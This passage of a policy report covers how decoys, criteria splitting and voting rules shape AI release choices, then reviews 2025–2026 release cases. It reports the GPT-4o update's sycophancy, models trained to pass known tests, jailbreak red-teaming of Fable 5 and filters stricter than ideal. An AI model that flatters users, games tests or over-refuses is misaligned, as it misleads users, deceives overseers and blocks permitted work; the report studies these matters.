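A cluster of dominated versions can appear on a chart without anyone intending to steer the choice. Developers train many versions, and most of the failures will be near the settings that the engineers explored most. These failures can be informative, since C's score is less likely to be a fluke if ten similar training runs all produced results close to it. Dimara and her co-authors similarly note that house buyers might reasonably infer from a crowded part of a chart that a type of house has a large market. A committee that wants this kind of evidence should ask for it directly, because a decoy's effect on the choice doesn't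 depend on whether the decoy is informative.

### The pull of the middle

The compromise effect is a tendency to choose an option because it lies between two others. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between Minolta cameras. People offered a $170 model and a $240 model split evenly between them. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 57% picked the $240 one, and the rest split about equally between the cheapest and the most expensive.

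Removing dominated options would not prevent the compromise effect, because all three cameras can be on the frontier. The effect predicts that a committee would lean towards version B if the developer showed it only A, B and C, and towards D if the developer showed it only C, D and E, even though all five versions are genuine and undominated.

An extreme option can also make the option next to it look better. Simonson and Tversky called this trade-off contrast, and Frederick and his co-authors illustrate it with three cars. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like good value. In the five-version example, moving from D to E adds 10 harmful answers for each extra point of capability, while moving from E to the reckless version F adds 150 for a single point. A committee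 that would never release F might still find E more reasonable after seeing F.

In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers on the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. All three effects reliably changed how often people chose one existing option relative to another. A change in relative share is a weaker result than a violation of regularity, which requires an option's absolute share to rise. For example, if a decoy takes customers only from the competitor, the target's relative share rises even though no more people choose it. For a committee that picks one version by vote, a change in relative shares could still decide the result. Lang reviewed how well such effects apply outside the laboratory and found the most solid support for attraction and compromise.

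### Splitting a criterion

The list of criteria can influence a choice as much as the list of options. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives. They described the objectives with three to six attributes in total, so some objectives had more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

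Suppose a committee member starts with two criteria, capability and harm, and gives each half of the weight. When scores are rescaled by their ranges, equal weights imply an exchange rate of 0.61, so C is best. The developer then replaces "capability" with separate scores for programming, mathematics and writing. If the member spreads the weight evenly over all four criteria, capability gets 75%. If the developer instead splits harm into biology, cyberattacks and fraud, the same even spread gives harm 75%.

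| Criteria shown | Weight on capability | Weight on harm | Exchange rate | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, harm | 50% | 50% | 0.61 | C |
| Three kinds of capability, harm | 75% | 25% | 0.20 | D |
| Capability, three kinds of harm | 25% | 75% | 1.84 | B |

Perfectly even weights are an extreme case, but a much smaller shift can change which version is best. D becomes the best version once capability's weight passes about 55%. B becomes the best only if harm's weight reaches about 70%.

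The evidence is stronger for groups than for individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that the average weights of large groups tend to be close to even and do not describe how any one person behaves. This tendency still matters for a committee that averages its members' weights, because the average would determine its choice.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for such biases in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. Their results mostly agreed with the laboratory finding that the size and structure of the list of objectives could substantially affect the weights. They found no evidence that people gave every objective the same weight. Because these were not controlled experiments, some of the differences may reflect what people cared about. An organisation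 may describe an objective in detail because it is important.

### Weights that ignore the range

In swing weighting, a chooser's weights should change when an added option widens the range of outcomes. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which von Nitzsch and Weber changed the ranges and found that people did not adjust their weights enough.

This could matter a good deal. In the earlier example, the chooser rated the improvement in harm at 100 and the improvement in capability at 60, which made C the best version. If F joins the comparison, harm ranges from 1 to 200, and the same chooser should lower the rating for capability to about 15. Suppose they lower it only to 40. Their new exchange rate is

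w = (31 ÷ 199) × (100 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.39

The best version is now D, so asking for new ratings may not be enough.

### Selective reporting on leaderboards

Beyond these experiments on how a display affects the people who see it, audits of AI reporting examine whether developers choose which true results to display. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the score they liked. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

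Like the tuned instructions that Dherin and colleagues retested, the best-scoring of many variants will tend to look better than it is, even if every score is reported honestly. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 4 points too high on average, more than the capability gap between D and E in the five-version example. In practice the variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is real.

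The Llama 4 variant that ranked near the top of the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. The leaderboard's operators said afterwards that they would update their policies. They also disputed parts of the audit and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which variant people prefer.

The audit is good evidence of selective reporting to the public, but it does not show that anyone arranged the options to steer a decision about which model to release. Meta's staff may have seen all 27 scores and chosen sensibly among them. To establish steering, an investigator would need to know which versions existed, which ones the decision makers saw, and in what form. This would probably require access to internal records.

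Developers can choose which safety results to publish in the same way. A developer that tests ten versions of a model on five safety benchmarks has 50 scores and may publish only a handful. Even if it published all five scores for the released version, outsiders would need the scores of the rejected versions to tell whether one of them was safer and only slightly less capable.

### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

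The simplest protection against decoys is to hide every dominated option, but this assumes that whoever prepares the chart knows all the criteria that matter to the chooser. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested two methods that leave the dominated options available at the start, using the same lottery tickets as before. In one experiment, some participants saw the undominated tickets outlined in orange. In the other, some participants had to delete tickets one by one until only their choice remained.

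| Method | People in the experiment | Decoy effect without the method | Decoy effect with it | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frontier | 207 | 11 points | 5 points | 6 points (−1 to 12) |
| Delete unwanted options | 203 | 8 points | 1.3 points | 7 points (2 to 11) |

Deletion and highlighting reduced the effect by almost the same amount. The evidence for deletion is stronger because its interval excludes zero, and little of the effect remained after it. The experiments used separate groups with different starting points, so they don't show that deletion is much better than highlighting.

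It is also unclear why deletion worked. The researchers hoped that people would delete the decoys first and then compare the two good tickets, but in 65% of trials participants deleted a good ticket while at least one decoy was still on the screen. The extra time may have helped, since participants who deleted tickets took about 14 minutes, compared with 6 for those who clicked on their choice. Highlighting, by contrast, cut the time from almost 9 minutes to just over 2. A committee choosing a model for millions of users has enough time to use deletion.

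More time to reconsider may help by itself. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that the attraction effect declines as people revise their choices. A committee could record a provisional choice and revisit it later with the options in a different order.

The 2018 study acknowledges that highlighting or deleting dominated options does not address the compromise effect, which works through options on the frontier. Showing different members different parts of the frontier would at least reveal whether their choices moved with the middle of the range they saw.

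Marttunen and colleagues report that the splitting bias persisted even in experiments where researchers told people to avoid it. Instead of warning people, some analysts have asked them to weight the main objectives before showing them how each one divides into parts. A committee could do the same by weighing capability against harm before it sees the separate benchmarks.

Another approach is to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a model in which people start from equal weights and don't move far enough towards their real preferences. In a simple version of this idea,

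stated weight = equal weight + k × (real weight − equal weight)

where k is the fraction of the distance that a person moves. Suppose a member really wants harm to have half the weight, but sees it as one of four criteria. The equal weight is 25%, and if k is 0.5 the member will state 37.5%. An analyst who used that figure would recommend D. An analyst who knew k could recover the real weight of 50% and recommend C. Estimating k would require asking the same people to weight more than one version of the list.

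Insensitivity to range seems easier to reduce. According to Marttunen and colleagues, it helps to show people the best and worst outcomes on each criterion while they set the weights, and to train them in what the weights mean.

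## Theory of who should decide: developers, regulators and voting

The members of a release committee and the staff who lay out its options usually work for the developer. Economists have long studied whether a decision should stay with the people who know most about it when others bear much of the risk, and voting theorists have studied how a group with conflicting preferences can choose one option. Their models give good reasons to limit a developer's freedom and some reasons not to take the decision away from it entirely. All of these models rest on assumptions that are only partly true of AI.

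### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose society's exchange rate, counting everyone's gains and losses, is 1 capability point per harmful answer. Version C of the five-version example then scores 71 − 8 = 63, ahead of B with 61 and D with 57.

When its model helps a criminal, the developer loses something through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, but the victims lose more. If the developer bears a fifth of the harm and others bear the rest, which economists call an externality, it acts on an exchange rate of 0.2. D then scores 73 and C only 69.4, so the developer releases D and society ends up 6 points worse off. This can happen even if nobody at the company is careless or dishonest.

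The developer doesn't receive all the benefits either, which complicates the argument. Its exchange rate is really

developer's w = society's w × (share of harm it bears ÷ share of benefit it receives)

A developer that bears a fifth of the harm and receives half of the benefit acts on 0.4 and still releases D. If it receives only a tenth of the benefit, it acts on 2 and releases B, which is more cautious than is best for society. This could well happen with ordinary health questions, where one bad answer makes the news and thousands of good ones earn the company very little.

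For catastrophes the imbalance is almost certainly reversed, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it bears at most a fifth of the loss, and that share shrinks as the damage grows.

### Making the developer pay

One remedy is to make the developer pay for the rest of the harm. The developer would then use an exchange rate of 1 and choose C by itself, so no official would need to know anything about the five versions.

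*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and administrative costs. For AI, the first factor favours lawsuits, since developers know their models best, but the second favours rules, at least for catastrophes, where the harm could exceed what a developer could pay.

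So does the third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. If victims recovered only 40% of their losses, a developer with no other reason to care about them would give those losses a weight of 0.4 and release D.

Insurance could cover losses larger than a company's own assets, and an insurer might insist on precautions. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurance works only to the extent that the law makes developers liable. In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, because companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay, and regulators lack information. Using both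 is generally better.

### Races between developers and between countries

Competition can lower a developer's exchange rate much further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share the risk of a single catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up.

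Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the answer is r, the monthly discount rate. For a lab in a race it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is 0.25% a month.
- κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, here 0.075.
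- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, here 0.5.

The first term is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second is 7.5%, which reflects winnings that one lab takes from another, with no gain for the industry. A racing lab therefore demands about 8.3%, roughly 33 times the common rule. If competition had the same effect on the choice among the five versions, an exchange rate of 1 would become 0.03, and the developer would release E.

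The table gives the results for the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

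These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ at the value that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, so the strength of competition for the prize is an assumption of the model, not a result. The common rule isn't ideal for society, because it ignores losses to everyone except the labs.

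A more robust lesson is that labs can partly offset rules about safety effort by racing faster. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduced the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the labs responded this way. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord, voluntary commitments signed in September 2026 that cover safety controls and audits but not speed. One lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule that slows all of them.

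Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without government. In their model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. With a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety forever than by racing forever when

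yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × profit growth

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and profit growth is the yearly rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If g is 0.5 and profits would grow by 10% a year, restraint is better for both firms once the risk exceeds 5% a year.

When the risk is high enough, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either restraint or racing can last, and two firms may keep racing because each expects the other to, even though both would gain from slowing down. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, since a cheating firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This is an argument for outside inspection even where no regulator sets a limit.

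*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the fear of losing the race determines whether each side moves first. In its model, the catastrophe would hurt both sides, so it cancels out of that decision. This is convincing if a company expects the same danger whoever wins, but less so if slowing down lowers the danger, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

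There is a little evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took their opponent's previous behaviour into account, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. If companies behave similarly, regulators should worry most about those trying to catch up.

Countries face the same problem as companies. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will choose too low an exchange rate for a model that criminals can use anywhere. A limit in one country also doesn't bind developers in another. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, governments could sometimes hold back without a treaty, but secret progress would make this harder, as it does for companies.

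### What the developer knows

The best argument for leaving the choice with the developer is that it knows which combinations of capability and safety are achievable. A regulator that chose a version itself might ask for one that nobody can build, or settle for version B when engineers had already found something better.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, should delegate to an expert with different aims. *Random Cap* (2026) explains that a principal who decides alone wastes the expert's knowledge, but giving the expert full discretion exposes the principal to the expert's bias. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who cannot use payments to steer the expert. The principal instead commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the expert picks from it. When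 their preferences are similar enough, the best set is an unbroken range.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the classic case. The best decision for the principal is a number between 0 and 1. Only the expert knows it, and all values are equally likely. The expert always wants a decision that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual decision and the best one. If the bias is below 0.5, the best rule is a ceiling of 1 − bias, which gives an average loss of

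bias² − (4/3) × bias³

If the bias is above 0.5, the principal should ignore the expert and choose 0.5.

| Expert's bias | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best ceiling | Loss if the principal ignores the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a small bias, the ceiling makes little difference, but ignoring the expert would be a serious mistake. With a bias of 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than ignoring the expert, and a ceiling is clearly better than both.

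For AI releases, the natural ceiling is a limit on harm. If a regulator allows no more than 8 harmful answers per 1,000 hazardous requests, the developer with an exchange rate of 0.2 can choose among A, B and C, and picks C. A developer with a rate of 0.01 would also pick C, so the regulator doesn't need to know how biased the developer is. A developer that is more cautious than society can still release B.

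### When the frontier moves

The regulator does need a fair idea of the frontier to set the limit at 8, and research can make that limit out of date. Suppose engineers find a method that produces two new versions, one with 74 points and 4 harmful answers and the other with 76 points and 8. At an exchange rate of 1, society prefers the first by 70 to 68. The developer prefers the second by 74.4 to 73.2, and the limit allows it. Society is still better off than it was with C, but the developer has used the whole advance to add capability, while society would have preferred to use some of it for safety.

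An old limit can also be too strict. If the new method produced a version with 90 points and 10 harmful answers, that version would score 80 for society, far above any other, but the limit would forbid it.

A charge on harm adapts better than a limit. If the developer already bears a fifth of the harm and the regulator charges it for the rest, the developer acts on an exchange rate of 1 and chooses what society wants in all of these cases. The regulator has to know society's exchange rate and the share the developer already bears, but not the frontier. However, a charge doesn't cap harm, and it fails when the developer couldn't pay. A charge therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, and a limit to catastrophic ones.

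The best form of limit also depends on which frontiers are likely. *Random Cap* gives a simple example in which the best rule isn't a ceiling, and shows that a principal who doesn't know these odds can do better by setting a ceiling at random than by fixing one. A regulator would have trouble defending a randomly chosen safety limit. Revising the limit regularly is more practical, although developers have less reason to improve safety if they expect every advance to bring a stricter limit.

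Delegation theory assumes that the expert knows the right answer. Developers know their models' capabilities and common failures better than anyone, but they too are partly guessing about rare catastrophes, which even a clean test result cannot rule out. The theory also assumes that the principal can tell whether a decision is permitted. A developer that runs its own tests, or trains its model to do well on a known test, could meet a limit in testing and exceed it in use.

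### Limits on a chain of companies

For many AI products, one company builds a general model and another adapts it, for example for hospitals or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe.

In their simplest game, safety is the only thing that matters. The general developer moves first and brings the product to some level of safety. The specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product and the companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own safety work:

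developer's payoff = its share of revenue − c₀ × (developer's contribution)²

specialist's payoff = its share of revenue − c₁ × (specialist's contribution)²

Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of final safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients, c₀ and c₁, are 1. Each company then earns 1 per unit of final safety. A company gains from adding safety until the cost of a little more equals the extra revenue, which happens at a contribution of 0.5. Without regulation, the developer supplies 0.5, the specialist adds 0.5, and final safety is 1.0. Each company earns revenue of 1 at a cost of 0.25, so its payoff is 0.75.

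Now a regulator requires final safety of at least 0.9 from the specialist, which is below the product's current level. The developer can now supply nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist complies because it still earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is better than leaving the market. The developer's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
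|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 from the specialist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the developer | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, a floor on the specialist backfires only between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing as before. A floor of 1.2 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit, so a slightly higher cost than the developer expected would drive the specialist out of the market.

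Safety floors for both companies raise safety to 1.2 and make both better off. Without floors, both contribute too little, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise, so they need the law to make the promise credible. This may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

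This example fixes an equal split, but in the paper the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. They also give an example with bargaining, in which revenue is 1 per unit and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. A floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer gets 88% of the revenue. The developer contributes almost as much as before, so a floor can backfire even if the developer keeps working on safety.

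They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose both performance and safety. The safety floor again backfired when it was set just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist.

The model leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for regulating AI. Its companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. A hospital will pay for an AI system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes with its patients, but few customers will pay extra for one that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon. Since that kind of safety brings in no revenue, the developer would contribute nothing to it even without regulation, so a safety floor on the specialist could not reduce the developer's contribution.

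In the theoretical model, the specialist can only add safety, but in practice further training can erode an AI model's safety. In the *MANAGERBENCH* tests, a single added instruction made some AI models much less careful. This strengthens the case for checking the final product as well as the general model.

### Developers who leave the frontier

So far, this section has assumed that every developer chooses a version on the frontier and errs only by using the wrong exchange rate. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, distinguishes several situations to examine when that assumption holds.

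In one scenario, the developer shares the values and beliefs of the people who worry about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. It tries to get the most safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up. A bigger lead should make such a developer safer, because it can then give up more usefulness. Redwood adds that the effect is weaker in practice, since advances leak to rivals. In the race experiment, participants who were behind took more risks, which fits this idea.

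In another scenario, the developer cares less about safety, but knowledgeable employees can bargain with it, for instance by threatening to quit. If they can choose what form its concessions take, they will ask for the measures that reduce risk most for the capability given up. For example, if a developer that wants to release E agrees to give up 9 capability points, the employees would ask for C, which cuts harmful answers from 50 to 8.

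This picture no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, poorly informed staff or the public. The developer then tries to satisfy these people, who may want measures that are easy to see or verify. It might give up the same 9 points for a visible filter that cuts harmful answers only to 25. D, with 77 points and 20 harmful answers, dominates the resulting version. Asking such a developer to care more about safety could produce more filters of the same kind. Redwood suggests that campaigners should push for particular measures and consider how easily outsiders can check them.

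A numerical limit on risk should avoid this problem, because the developer could meet it in whatever way cost the least. But a Redwood researcher thinks such a limit is unlikely to work for the risk of AI taking control from humans. The researcher expects AI companies to impose a risk of perhaps 10% or 20% a year. Governments that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than argue over whether to allow 10% or 20%, so the researcher would distrust any official assessment that found a company safely below a threshold. This is one person's forecast, and many people would put the risk much lower. Still, the delegation argument has a real weakness here, because it needs a measure of harm that both sides accept.

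Redwood defines safety by the beliefs of the person who wants more of it, and acknowledges that people concerned about AI risk disagree. Outsiders who seem to be asking for the wrong measure may therefore care about a harm that the developer's tests leave out, such as harm to children. The version with the conspicuous filter might do better than D at limiting that harm.

### Voting on the exchange rate

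Whoever sets a limit or a charge needs an exchange rate, and the members of a regulator's board will disagree about it as much as the members of a release committee. Suppose five people have these rates:

| Person | Exchange rate | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | E |
| 2 | 0.3 | D |
| 3 | 0.8 | C |
| 4 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 10 | A |

If each person votes for a favourite, all five versions tie. But if the group compares the versions in pairs, C beats B and D by 3 votes to 2, and A and E by 4 to 1.

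If the versions of an AI model are arranged from safest to most capable, each person may have a favourite and like the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that, when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median favourite beats every alternative by majority vote, as Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*.

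Black also showed that nobody can gain by lying. Person 5 could claim a rate of 50 instead of 10, but the median would still be 0.8. Person 4 can move the median only by claiming a rate below 0.8, and that would push the result towards D and away from B, which person 4 wants.

Averaging the rates, by contrast, gives people a reason to exaggerate. A committee that averages its members' weights has this problem. The mean here is 2.63, so the group would choose B. If person 5 claims 50, the mean rises to 10.63 and the group chooses A, as person 5 wanted. Person 1 would then have a reason to claim zero or even less, and the claimed rates would soon be a poor guide to people's true rates.

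If everyone is honest and a capability point is worth the same to each person, the mean gives the version with the highest total score. The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. By person 5's standard, C scores 49 points below A, while person 3 would lose only 3 points if B were chosen instead of C.

The median also doesn't reflect why people feel as they do. If person 5 knows of a route to catastrophe that the others have missed, the group should hear that evidence before voting, because person 5's vote would count no more than anyone else's.

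A group can build caution into its voting rule without giving members a reason to exaggerate. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules that use only people's favourites, treat everyone alike, never choose an option that everyone likes less than another, and give nobody a reason to lie. He proved that every such rule adds fixed ballots to the real ones and takes the median of them all. With five voters, there are four fixed ballots.

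| Fixed ballots | Version chosen |
|---|---|
| 2 for A, 2 for E | C |
| 3 for A, 1 for E | B |
| 4 for A | A |

The first row gives the ordinary median. With the second, the group moves to a more capable version only if at least four of the five people want to go that far. With the third, the most cautious person decides. A regulator that wanted a higher bar for riskier releases could therefore choose the fixed ballots in advance without giving its members a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

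### Three criteria and voting in circles

These results hold only when everyone can arrange the options along the same line. They can do this when weighing capability against a single measure of harm. If the group scores biological and cyber harm separately, the frontier becomes a surface, and majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Suppose three versions have these marks, with 3 as the best on each criterion:

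| Version | Capability | Safety in biology | Cybersafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

None of the three model versions, X, Y and Z, is better than another on every measure. One of the three committee members votes on capability, one on cybersafety and one on biological safety. Y beats X by 2 votes to 1 because it is better on both kinds of safety. Z beats Y on capability and cybersafety, and X beats Z on capability and biological safety. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the committee votes on one pair and then compares the winner with the third version, the third version always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes.

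McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles generally extend across almost the whole range of options. A chair who controls the agenda can therefore lead the group from nearly any option to nearly any other, including a dominated one. In the example, if the committee starts with Z, the chair can propose X, which beats Z, and then Y, which beats X. The chair then proposes a worse version of Z, with marks of 1.9, 0.9 and 2.9. It beats Y by 2 votes to 1, so the committee ends up with a version that all three members like less than Z.

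A real chair would find this harder. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the chair has to know everyone's preferences, and that members have to vote for what they prefer at each step without looking ahead. Moving the group far from the centre of its members' views may also take an impractically long series of votes. The chair has less power the closer the members' preferences are to having a single centre.

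If the final vote is always between the surviving proposal and the existing choice, the group cannot end up with something a majority likes less than what it already had. In the example, the poor copy would lose to Z by three votes to none.

Requiring a larger majority can also help a group settle on a choice. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no alternative can win more than 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite, even with several criteria. Under those conditions, a group that required two thirds to change its choice could settle on that favourite. But the requirement also makes a bad starting choice harder to remove.

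No voting rule determines who should have a vote. If only the first three of the five people sit on the developer's committee, the median exchange rate is 0.3 and they release D. If only the last three sit on a regulator's board, the median is 2 and they require B. The two groups could reach these different decisions even if both voted honestly under the same rule. People abroad whom a model's misuse might harm usually have no vote in either group, so even a fair vote within one country can leave out much of the harm that justified taking the decision away from the developer.

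## The record of release decisions, 2025 to 2026

Developers made the release decisions of 2025 and 2026 largely by themselves, and the public usually learned only which version they had picked. Complaints sometimes led a developer to change its decision within days. In June 2026 the US government overrode a developer's choice, and the public lost access to an AI model for nearly three weeks. None of these decision-makers published how much capability they would give up for a given gain in safety.

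### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

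OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. So the company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough to hold back an update with good scores. It decided they were not, and completed the release on April 25.

The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognised a possible risk to mental health. Late on April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28 it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

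The update probably looked better than the old version on some of the measures OpenAI was using and no worse on the rest. A sycophancy test would have shown that the old version was still better in one respect. The balance had already shifted during training, when OpenAI combines several reward signals whose weights affect how the model behaves. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its engineers had in effect reduced the weight on avoiding sycophancy relative to other goals without meaning to, and none of its release tests could detect this.

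One bad release isn't enough evidence to conclude that testers' impressions should generally outweigh user tests. Whether they should depends on how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A choice of personalities would help people who dislike flattery, but it might not help someone who wants encouragement for a harmful plan, because that person could choose the most agreeable setting.

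### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for a general release. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* names Apple and NVIDIA among those organisations.

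Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in April Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough, yet it released a public version less than three months later. On June 9 it launched one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity filters lifted.

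When one of Fable 5's filters fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal". The rate varied widely between users, so a biologist might have set off the filters in almost every session and a novelist in none.

Anthropic could have kept the model with its partners, waited for more precise filters, or released it immediately with broad ones. It chose to release it with broad filters, which suggests that it valued speed over precision but does not show how much capability it would give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

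The company had a good deal of evidence about the filters. It paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

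The evidence on biology was harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes tests of the two models, reports an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

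Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the task was beneficial. Still, the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise, and Anthropic fears it could do the same for a weapons programme. The company concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore filtered nearly all biology questions in Fable 5.

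At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Deciding how many harmless questions to block because of that assessment is a separate judgement.

### Whether the filters were too strict

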